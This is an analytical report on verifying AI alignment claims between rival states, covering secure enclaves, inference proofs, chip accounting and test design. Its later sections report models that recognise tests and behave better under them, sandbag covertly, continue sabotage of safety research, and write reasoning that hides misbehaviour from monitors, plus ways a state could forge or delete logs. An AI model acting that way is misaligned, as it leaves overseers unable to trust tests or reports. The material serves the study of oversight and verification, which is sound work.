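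The measuring tool can add more time than the enclave. In another set of measurements by McCann-Sayles and Verma, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The tool switches off a shortcut that lets the GPU run many operations from a single instruction, so the processor has to send each instruction separately. They think better software could reduce the delay.

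B could instead let A's experts study B-7 in a guarded room, on a computer with no outside connection. They could examine anything B allowed, including the weights, but could take away only what they remembered.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, tampering with it, and testers who keep their access after the work ends. The paper covers independent evaluators and excludes government regulators. A rival state would have more resources and more reason than an independent evaluator to steal the model or tamper with it.

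| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Guarded room |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's weights | Hidden if the hardware is sound | Hidden by mathematics | Exposed to A's experts |
| A's questions | Hidden if the hardware is sound | Visible to B | Visible to B if B owns the computer |
| Main cost | Under 5% to about 40% more computing time | Dozens of times more computing | Guards, searches and travel |
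| Depth of access | Black-box now, grey-box in trials | Black-box | Up to white-box |
| What the states must trust | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | The mathematics and the proof software | The guards and the searches |

The enclave is the best of the three methods for a secret behavioural test because it is the only one that protects both sides' secrets. Unlike the other two, though, it relies on the chip maker for that protection.

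### Whose chips

Both pilots used American chips in American clouds. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud with processors from AMD and NVIDIA, and the 2026 tests ran on Google's cloud with processors from Intel and NVIDIA. Both pilots used OpenMined's software, PySyft. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

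China can read the software, because it is open source, but the chips are harder to check. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against them. If the United States tested a Chinese model this way, both companies would be subject to American law, and China would fear that Washington could order them to cooperate. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip in a Chinese cloud. Dong writes that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and the same objection applies to American chips.

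In Cankaya's proposal for data centres, each state supplies machines it trusts and the two states compare results. This solves only half of this problem, because it makes the result more reliable but puts the secrets at greater risk. If A's machine and B's machine both run the test, a false result will show up unless both machines are faulty in the same way. But both machines would then hold the weights and the questions, so A's machine could leak the weights to A, and B's machine could leak the questions to B.

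### How inspectors planned to measure warheads

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when they tried to confirm that an object was a real warhead. Measuring the object's radiation can confirm this, but it can also reveal how the warhead works. The country that owns the warhead needs to be sure that the instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspectors need to be sure that it gives a true reading.

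Their main solution was the information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Some designs check for attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the attribute method in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002, so that the agency could inspect material from dismantled weapons without learning design secrets. The technical work made good progress, but the governments never used the system. A and B could likewise build a working enclave and still not agree to use it.

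Britain and Norway began working on warhead inspections together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspectors. They used a mock weapon with a harmless substitute for the nuclear material, so British secrets were not at risk. They also designed an information barrier together. But as allies, they had little reason to sabotage each other's equipment.

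*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a different method, in which the instrument never records the secret. Suppose that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a detector at a certain spot (the numbers are invented). Before the inspection, B secretly loads that detector with 700 counts, so that the total will be 1,000, the figure both sides agreed on in advance. B loads the other detectors so that they will also reach 1,000, and the inspectors see the same number everywhere, whatever the warhead's design. A fake that adds 400 counts at that spot would bring the total to 1,100 and be exposed.

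B might try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, B must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the template and which on the object being tested. If B has prepared the sets differently, it will be caught half the time. After five rounds with new detectors, its chance of escaping is 1 in 32. The method also allows for random variation in real counts. The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations.

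The template method does not transfer well to alignment, because no model is known to be aligned, so none can serve as the template. The attribute method transfers better, since A can ask a yes-or-no question about whether a failure rate is below an agreed limit. Random choice also transfers, and the states would already use it to select the questions.

The comparison is weakest on hardware. An information barrier can use electronics simple enough for an expert to examine part by part, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and no inspector could check them all.

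### Equipment both states could use

Dong argues that verification between rivals has to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed." Rivals share some interest in the technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include people from OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, has a section on secure infrastructure for evaluations.

If A and B designed a new chip together, each could examine every part of the plan. But they would still have to watch the factory make it, and designing a chip that can run a frontier model takes years. American officials would also hesitate to teach Chinese engineers how to build one.

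The states could inspect existing machines sooner. Suppose A supplies ten identical machines, and B chooses five at random to take apart. If A has tampered with three of the ten, B has a 92% chance of choosing at least one of them. B's experts would then have to recognise the change, which might be tiny. They also couldn't tell from the machines whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of each chip's secret numbers, and that copy would be enough to forge an attestation.

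B would not need to trust A's chip if the test took place in a shielded room with no outside connection. A could bring a machine that it trusts to such a room in B's country, where B would load the weights and A would load the questions. The machine would report only a pass or a fail, on a display simple enough for both states to inspect. Even if A had rigged the machine, the display could leak no more than one bit per test. B would then destroy the machine so that A could not recover the weights from it.

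This arrangement protects the weights physically, but it leaves A's questions on a machine in B's territory. Researchers have published attacks on enclaves by people with physical access to the machine. Guards from both states would therefore have to watch the machine from the moment it arrived until B destroyed it. If the guards failed, A would lose the secrecy of questions it was about to retire anyway, but would also have to worry that B had altered the result. A should keep its most dangerous questions out of such a test.

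B would also have to adapt its software to run on A's chips, which takes time and could slightly change the model's answers. To test an American model, China would need enough powerful chips of its own to run it. These chips could be slower than American ones, because a test that takes a month instead of a week is still useful.

A and B could practise this with an openly released model and published questions, much as Britain and Norway did with their mock weapon. Each state would try to steal the other's files and falsify the result, then show the other its methods. If A got the weights out of the room, B would lose no secrets, and both would know what to fix before B brought in B-7.

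## Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

Suppose the guards do their job, and the file that B loads in the shielded room passes 3,000 trials without a single attack. A has learned something about that file, but it still doesn't know:

- whether the file was B-7, the model that B declared
- whether B-7 is the model that B's ministries and laboratories use every day
- whether B has other models that it never declared

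Even a perfect test cannot settle any of these, because B decides what to load before the test and what to run afterwards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* mentions a commercial version of this problem called fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model but shows auditors an unbiased one.

Two models sold under the same name can behave differently even when no one is trying to deceive an inspector. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that sell access to Kimi K2, an openly released Chinese model. On coarse measures of how the model used tools, some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version.

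### Fingerprinting more than the weights

If B publishes a hash of its weights as a commitment when it declares B-7, the two states can check that A tested the declared model. The test machine hashes the weights file it loads, and the states compare the result with the published hash.

A mismatch reveals fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), but not how much it matters. The number changes completely whether B has rounded the weights slightly to save memory or trained the model to ignore its overseers. The agreement therefore needs a rule for updates, such as requiring a new commitment and at least a short new test for each version.

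B can also change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. If B gives B-7 access to a payment system after the test, the model can misuse money in ways the test didn't cover. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each job) can make the model more aggressive. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack showed how much the instructions and software around a model matter.

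B should therefore commit to the whole configuration. The design in *FlashProve-Next* covers the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. But B's engineers will want to change prompts and tools every week. The states could agree on a list of permitted prompts and tools, and test the riskiest combinations. B would then need a new test only when it uses a prompt or tool that isn't on the list.

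### Recomputing what the model wrote

A commitment does not show which model a ministry is using. A could send questions to the ministry's system and compare the answers with those from the sealed test. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical comparison of this kind that detected various distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per question. But without the original weights, an outsider can only tell whether a model's answers have changed over time. B might also recognise A's questions and send them to the genuine B-7.

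Checking outputs that the system has already produced for its normal users is safer. A reruns the committed model on the same prompt and compares the results. But the results often differ even when the model is the same. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Computers round as they add, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with how busy the machine is.

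The method allows for rounding differences between machines. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can recreate it. In experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the checker used the same seed. Where a token differs, the checker measures how far its score fell below that of the token the checker's own calculation picked. Rounding usually produces small gaps, such as 12.40 against 12.41 (invented scores), while a different model tends to produce larger ones. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the text if the average is higher than machines running the claimed model produce.

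With 300 tokens of output, roughly 200 words, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to four bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The experiments used models with at most 30 billion weights and tested for rounding, wrong settings and software faults, but not for retraining to misbehave. If a retrained copy produced the same tokens as B-7 in nearly all ordinary work, A would need more text to detect it.

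Rerunning the model to check a text takes less computation than the original run, because the checker can process the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. But to do this A needs the weights, the prompt and the seed, which B will not hand over. The rerun therefore has to take place in a guarded room or an enclave, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes.

### Opening a few entries in the record

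*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, describes a check that takes less computation because it doesn't rerun the model. The check relies on a model's layered structure, in which each unit combines numbers from the layer before.

1. B publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. When the model answers a question, B records every intermediate number and commits to the record.
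3. A sends a random number. This selects one unit in the last layer, then one of the units that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. B opens the entries along this path, together with the numbers and weights that went into them, and A recalculates each one.

Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and 1. Ignoring the final adjustment that real models apply, its value should be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If B recorded 4.7, A rejects the answer. A follows a path instead of checking scattered units because two models may look almost the same in their early layers, and because the path ends at the input, which B cannot change.

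The paper compares this method with the zkLLM system on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

| | Sampling-based proof | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| B's main work | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record | 388.3 seconds to prove the run |
| A's check | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

B's work is almost 67,000 times faster, but the method requires an honest commitment to the weights. The test machine can ensure this by calculating the commitment from the file it tests. B also has to reveal the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect.

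Another assumption is that models with different behavior also produce different intermediate numbers. The paper tested this by comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5% on average, and found measurable differences on every path it examined. This is encouraging for A, because a dishonest B might well substitute a version of B-7 from before its safety training.

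The strongest results apply when B runs another model and honestly records that model's numbers. B could instead forge the record. The paper reports tests of several kinds of forgery, including about 3.5 million path checks against one kind on Llama, and none of the forgeries passed. But it leaves open whether a cleverer forger could succeed. If B falsifies one unit in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. A would need about 12,000 paths to have a 95% chance of finding the false entry.

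A can accumulate the weights that B reveals in these proofs. In a layer of 4,096 units, one path exposes all the weights leading into one unit. After 300 proofs, A would have about 7% of that layer's weights, and after 3,000 proofs about 52%. B should therefore allow this check only where A cannot leave with a copy of what B reveals.

*FlashProve-Next* hides the weights and prompts, but its default settings accept a response even if almost half of its tokens break the committed rule. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The design is meant to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model, which usually means replacing a large part of the calculation. B, however, might be willing to pay to run two models, and a single altered command in a long agent run could do harm.

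### Who chooses the sample

Suppose 1% of the outputs that B attributes to B-7 come from another model. A randomly chosen output is genuine with probability 0.99, so 300 random outputs are all genuine with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one substitute:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The answer depends much more on how often B cheats than on how many outputs B's models produced, and is practically the same for a million outputs as for a billion.

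| Share of outputs from another model | Chance of finding one in 300 | Chance of finding one in 3,000 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | About 30,000 |

These figures hold only if A recognises every substitute it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching B with 300 outputs falls from 95% to 78%.

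False alarms are also a problem. Karvonen and colleagues report their results at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 300 genuine outputs would produce about three false alarms. If 1% of the outputs were substitutes, A would see about six alarms, and could easily mistake one case for the other. The states could avoid most false alarms by requiring software that always adds numbers in the same order, because an honest rerun on identical chips would then match exactly.

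The calculation fails if B chooses which outputs A can sample, because B would offer 300 genuine ones and A would have no chance of catching it. B could also hide the substitution less obviously by leaving outputs out of the log. Suppose its models produce a million outputs, including 10,000 from the other model, and B deletes 9,900 of those before A draws its sample. A's chance of finding a substitute with 300 checks falls to 3%. If B deletes all 10,000, A could check every remaining output and find nothing wrong.

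B therefore has to commit to each output before A chooses what to check. *VeriLLM* (2025) draws the positions to audit only after operators have posted their commitments, and operators cannot tell an audit from a normal request. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the operator send the user a commitment with every answer and keep about 1 kB of data per token for a later audit. At that rate, if B's models wrote a trillion tokens a day (an invented figure), B would store about a million gigabytes of new records daily, which it could delete after an agreed time.

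A customer of a commercial service can complain if an answer arrives without a commitment. But B's customers may be its own ministries, which could agree to keep quiet, so A needs an independent record of what the models produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. B would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic, so an output missing from B's log would show up as unexplained traffic. However, a recorder on the outside connection would miss agents that work entirely inside the data centre, and it wouldn't cover data centres that A doesn't know about.

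### Looking for undeclared models

A cannot search B's territory for model files, which fit on portable drives, but it can try to account for the chips B would need to train or run models at large scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides this task into checking for undeclared work in known data centres and checking for hidden data centres. It describes six largely independent layers of verification that could help with both.

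| Layer | How it would help account for computing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work, or refuse to run work that breaks the rules | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development; the strongest taps require redesigned hardware |
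| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work, and trusted chips rerun parts of it | Needs better methods, and possibly millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden sites or work | Could start soon; reliability unknown |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Could start soon; reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden sites, chip purchases and projects | Already in use; reliability unknown |

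Sensors are useful because B could hide work by exaggerating how much computing its declared jobs need. If a job needs 950 chips and B declares 1,000, B can use the other 50 for undeclared work. To detect this, A would have to estimate how efficiently the job could run and compare that estimate with the chips' power use.

Even a small gap in accounting for chip use could hide a large project. Suppose A knows of 100,000 chips and can account for 95% of their working time over three months. The other 5% equals 5,000 chips running for the whole period. That would qualify as large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips for several months.

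Developers have begun testing some of this equipment. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on one rack of NVIDIA chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. These are the developers' own descriptions, and one rack is a very small fraction of a country's chips.

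Scher and Thiergart also propose a registry of what each chip does, with trusted computers rerunning some of the declared work. They say it is "a tall order" to have a data centre that both states trust enough for this. A simpler idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but an external link too slow for the group to join a large training run. The link could still carry text, so B could still run an undeclared model on the group.

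Scher and Thiergart recommend finding hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. If B allowed it, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could also help confirm where new chips are by measuring how quickly the chips answer messages from computers in known places, but B could fake this if it extracted a chip's secret key. Most of the other mechanisms in their 2024 report still needed years of research.

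Chips already in use are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch looked for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better. But a state hiding a site would make the search harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests sting operations against people trading in unmonitored chips.

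B might put a data centre under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether this could work on the scale needed to train frontier models. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have experience building such sites, so B might have to involve outsiders who could reveal the site.

Accounting for chips is much better at limiting a secret training project than at finding a secret model, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. In the Pour Demain trial, eight GPUs were enough to run a model with about 744 billion weights, so B could run an altered copy of B-7 on a few machines in an ordinary office. A might be able to rule out a hidden project with 50,000 chips, but it has no comparable way to rule out one with eight. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes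 intractable as sites get smaller.

According to Baker and colleagues, a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose A has a 95% chance of catching a substituted model but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. B will build the data centre, so its chance of being caught is 30%. That would deter B under the heavy penalty in the earlier calculation, but not under the light one. A would therefore gain more from searching for hidden chips than from checking another thousand outputs.

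## Testing models that may behave differently when they are tested

Suppose B is hiding nothing. It has no secret data centre, it loads the real B-7 in the shielded room, and its ministries use exactly the same file. B-7 could still pass the test and attack somebody a month later, because some models can distinguish a test from ordinary work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

A therefore faces two risks. The first is that B's government may prepare B-7 for the test. Sealed questions and random checks make that harder, and a heavy penalty may deter it. The second is that B-7 may recognise the test and behave differently without anyone in B knowing. It could do so even if it had never seen the questions, because the situation might look like a test. Penalties and whistleblowers wouldn't help in that case, since B's officials and developers would be honestly mistaken about the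 model.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model can make B's sincere claim false. Suppose B-7 attacks computers outside its instructions in 0.5% of the jobs it believes are real, and never when it believes it is in a test. It recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests. Its attack rates are then

in tests: 5% × 0.5% = 0.025%

in use: 90% × 0.5% = 0.45%.

B-7 has about a 47% chance of making no attacks in 3,000 test runs. If it makes none, B would claim in good faith that the attack rate is below 0.1%, when the rate in use is above 0.4%. Extra test runs would not correct the mistake, because they would only measure the test rate of 0.025% more precisely.

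A model can come to behave differently under testing even if nobody intended it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded can earn the same reward in training as one that always behaves well. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that the reward-based training used for commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

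A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it expects no real consequences. Such misbehavior is dangerous if the model is wrong about being in a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it mistook a real network for a simulated one.

### How often models notice

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published tests of whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. The models' ability to recognise the tests complicated the results, so the researchers looked for where in training it came from, and OpenAI described the findings in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). They examined versions of the model o3 from a stage of training that rewarded capabilities, before any safety training. Over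 this stage, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

The model misbehaved about as often at the end of this stage as at the start, so noticing a test did not by itself make it behave well. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests noticing has some effect. When researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove remarks about being tested, covert misbehaviour increased, and when they inserted such remarks, it decreased.

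Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues, who include staff of Britain's AISI, gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three American companies scored higher than that company's older ones. The scores reflect the models' ability only if they answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

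Developers' own reports from 2026 are less precise. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two measures gave conflicting results on whether that model's awareness had risen. Apollo also tested Astra before its release. The AI news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, because of the higher rates of awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

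All these rates depend heavily on what the researchers count. Hobbhahn recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, while Li and colleagues cite an Apollo report that put the rate at up to a third of runs in certain tests. If an alignment milestone set a limit on evaluation awareness, the states would first have to agree on which tests to use and what to count.

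### Reading what the model writes

Many of these figures come from the reasoning that models write out before they act, which developers also monitor for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it warned that this monitoring had become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and has better control over that reasoning. The trade publication Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

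OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But if the flags depended on the written reasoning, part of that improvement may only mean that Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't rely on written reasoning.

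Later models may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, in which a model repeats part of its internal calculation before writing the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

A foreign tester may not see the model's reasoning, since B would withhold it to prevent copying. Even a friendly government has had this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. With its reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this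 is weak evidence that it didn't notice.

Later British tests showed that what a model tells the user may not match its reasoning. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on four Claude models, which the institute placed partway through a sabotage attempt to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. In 65% of the cases where its earlier reasoning had discussed sabotage and it continued, its reasoning did not match what it told the user. The mismatch rate for two older models was 5% to 8%. In the mismatched cases, a tester who could not see the reasoning would have had to find the sabotage in the work itself.

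B could let a monitor inside the enclave read B-7's written reasoning and report only how many runs looked suspicious. This would keep the text from A, but the monitor would still miss any reasoning that B-7 didn't write down.

### Doing badly on purpose

A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. If B-7 did this without B's knowledge, B would sincerely report that B-7 could not break into a network, and both states would take too few precautions.

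OpenAI and Apollo tested o3 for sandbagging by telling it that a score above a certain level would stop its release, without giving it a goal of its own. At the end of capability training, o3 misbehaved in 1.7% of runs. The released version, which had gone through further training that included alignment training, misbehaved in 10.8%. So training meant to make a model safer does not necessarily reduce sandbagging.

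According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." A would have even less chance of catching B-7 sandbagging, because A knows less than B about what B-7 can normally do.

### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could generally do little more than send questions and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough, because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

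Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum needed for an audit, arguing in part that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is true of a program that responds the same way to identical inputs and receives the same inputs in tests as in use, but not of a model that detects differences between the two settings and acts on them.

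Later audits have largely supported Casper and colleagues. The institute found the mismatch in Mythos Preview because it could read the model's reasoning. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened some of Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. A black-box test would have recorded only the better behaviour, although Hobbhahn cautions that questions about cause and effect remain.

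| Access | What A could conclude about B-7 | What A still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, answers only | How often it attacked in these test runs | Whether it held back because it noticed the test |
| Black-box, with written reasoning | How often it wrote about being tested, and whether its reasoning matched its answers | How often it noticed without writing so |
| Grey-box | Whether its internal signals differ between tests and ordinary work | Whether those signals change its behaviour |
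| White-box | Whether it attacks more when A weakens the signals | Whether A found every signal that matters |

White-box access also helps against sandbagging, because A can train the model a little more on a task it did badly on. If its score jumps after a few examples, it was probably hiding the ability, though the training may have taught it something new.

Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy its weights. An enclave could in principle give A this kind of access, though B would need to limit the results A receives to protect the weights.

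### More realistic tests

A's simplest remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. Souly and colleagues recorded their own institute's use of a coding assistant, summarised the tasks and ran them again in a simulated environment. When they showed models a real session and a simulated one, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models still recognised the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research, often because the stakes were unusually high, which realistic software cannot hide. Souly and colleagues argue that this recognition matters less if the same task would make the model just as suspicious in real use. But B-7 might eventually get a job whose details convinced it that the stakes were real, and A's test would not show what B-7 would do then.

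Test designers also have to allow for a model's false beliefs. Hobbhahn's team wrote a scenario about the successor to one of OpenAI's o4-mini models, but the model insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5. The team changed the scenario until the model found it plausible.

A would find it harder to make its tests realistic than the British institute did. A has no records of how B's ministries use B-7, and if B supplied some, B would choose which ones. The sealed room and simulated network that protect both states' secrets also make the test recognizable, because few ministries work under those conditions. B-7 might even work out who was testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures meant to prevent this.

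### Watching ordinary use

A could have monitors check B-7's ordinary work for months instead of staging a test. Models seldom write about being graded when they do ordinary work. When OpenAI sampled recent use, it confirmed reasoning about being graded in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

But ordinary work rarely tempts a model to misbehave. If B-7 has an opportunity to attack another computer in one job out of 10,000 (an invented figure), A would have to watch 30 million jobs to see 3,000 opportunities. B-7 might also behave well only because it expects someone to read the logs. OpenAI warns that such a model could misbehave wherever it believes nobody is monitoring it. Even a year of perfect behavior would not show what B-7 would do in an emergency that didn't occur that year.

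### Comparing versions

B could keep copies of B-7 from several points in its training and let A run the same tests on each. If attacks became rarer in later copies, the improvement would be more believable if B-7 had not also become better at recognizing tests. If it had, A should suspect that B-7 had only learned to behave well when tested.

One result from OpenAI's o3 shows why A still could not be sure. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% in the released version. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning discussed grading or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. States could present such numbers as an alignment milestone, but OpenAI says it does not yet know whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing about being graded.

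The choice of ordinary records can also distort comparisons between countries' models. Li and colleagues found that the model that produced the records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Records from Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging, and the choice of records could change the ranking of the judges. If A compared its own model with B-7 using only records from A's companies, some of the measured difference between the models might come from the records. Li and colleagues recommend using ordinary records from the same model family as the model under test, so B would again have to supply the records for B-7.

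### Measuring recognition inside an enclave

Internal measurements don't depend on what the model writes. Li and colleagues cite researchers who could tell from the activations of an openly released Llama model whether it was processing a test. The researchers used a probe, a simple formula fitted to test and non-test examples. A could load a probe into the enclave along with its questions and take out only the share of runs in which B-7 appeared to recognise the test.

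A could then weaken the signal the probe found and repeat the test. Suppose B-7 makes no attacks in 3,000 normal runs but makes 60 attacks when the signal is weakened (again, invented numbers). Tampering with a model can also damage it, so A should weaken an unrelated signal by the same amount for comparison. If that produces only two attacks, weakening the model's recognition of the test probably caused most of the 60, and A should reject the claim. The enclave would release the three attack counts but none of the activations.

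If all three counts were zero, A would have better evidence than a black-box test can give, but B-7 might recognise tests through another signal the probe missed. A should keep the probe secret from B. OpenAI warns that training a model against a probe can make the model better at avoiding detection, so B could spoil the measurement even while honestly trying to fix the problem. A could try the probe on models with planted flaws, but this would give only a rough idea of how much the probe misses.

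## Proving methods on shared reference models instead of national models

A could learn much more about what its probe misses by trying it on dozens of models with planted flaws. Any openly released model would do, so A would not need B-7, and B's researchers could repeat the experiment. The agreement could therefore use a scientific result that anyone can reproduce as its milestone instead. It might let training resume once someone publishes a method that finds at least 80% of the flaws hidden in copies of an agreed reference model and wrongly flags at most 5% of the clean copies (both percentages are invented).

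Testing the method on a shared reference model would remove several of A's difficulties. Both states would hold the model's weights, so B would have no secret weights to protect and could not swap in a different model. A laboratory in a third country could rerun the trial and publish its own figures. A could also use the method, which it couldn't if B only reported a good result for B-7. But A would still not know whether the method works on a frontier model, or whether B uses it on its own models.

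### What auditing games have found so far

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In an early game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the goal of exploiting faults in the way training rewarded it, then trained it to keep the goal secret. Three of four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

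People cannot repeat the same game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same model to AI auditors, which remember nothing from earlier runs. A single AI auditor found the goal 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the auditors' ability, because Anthropic also used this model while developing them.

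Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of 56 models. They planted 14 flaws, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, using four training recipes for each. Their AI auditor could name ten possible flaws per model and succeeded if one was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool.

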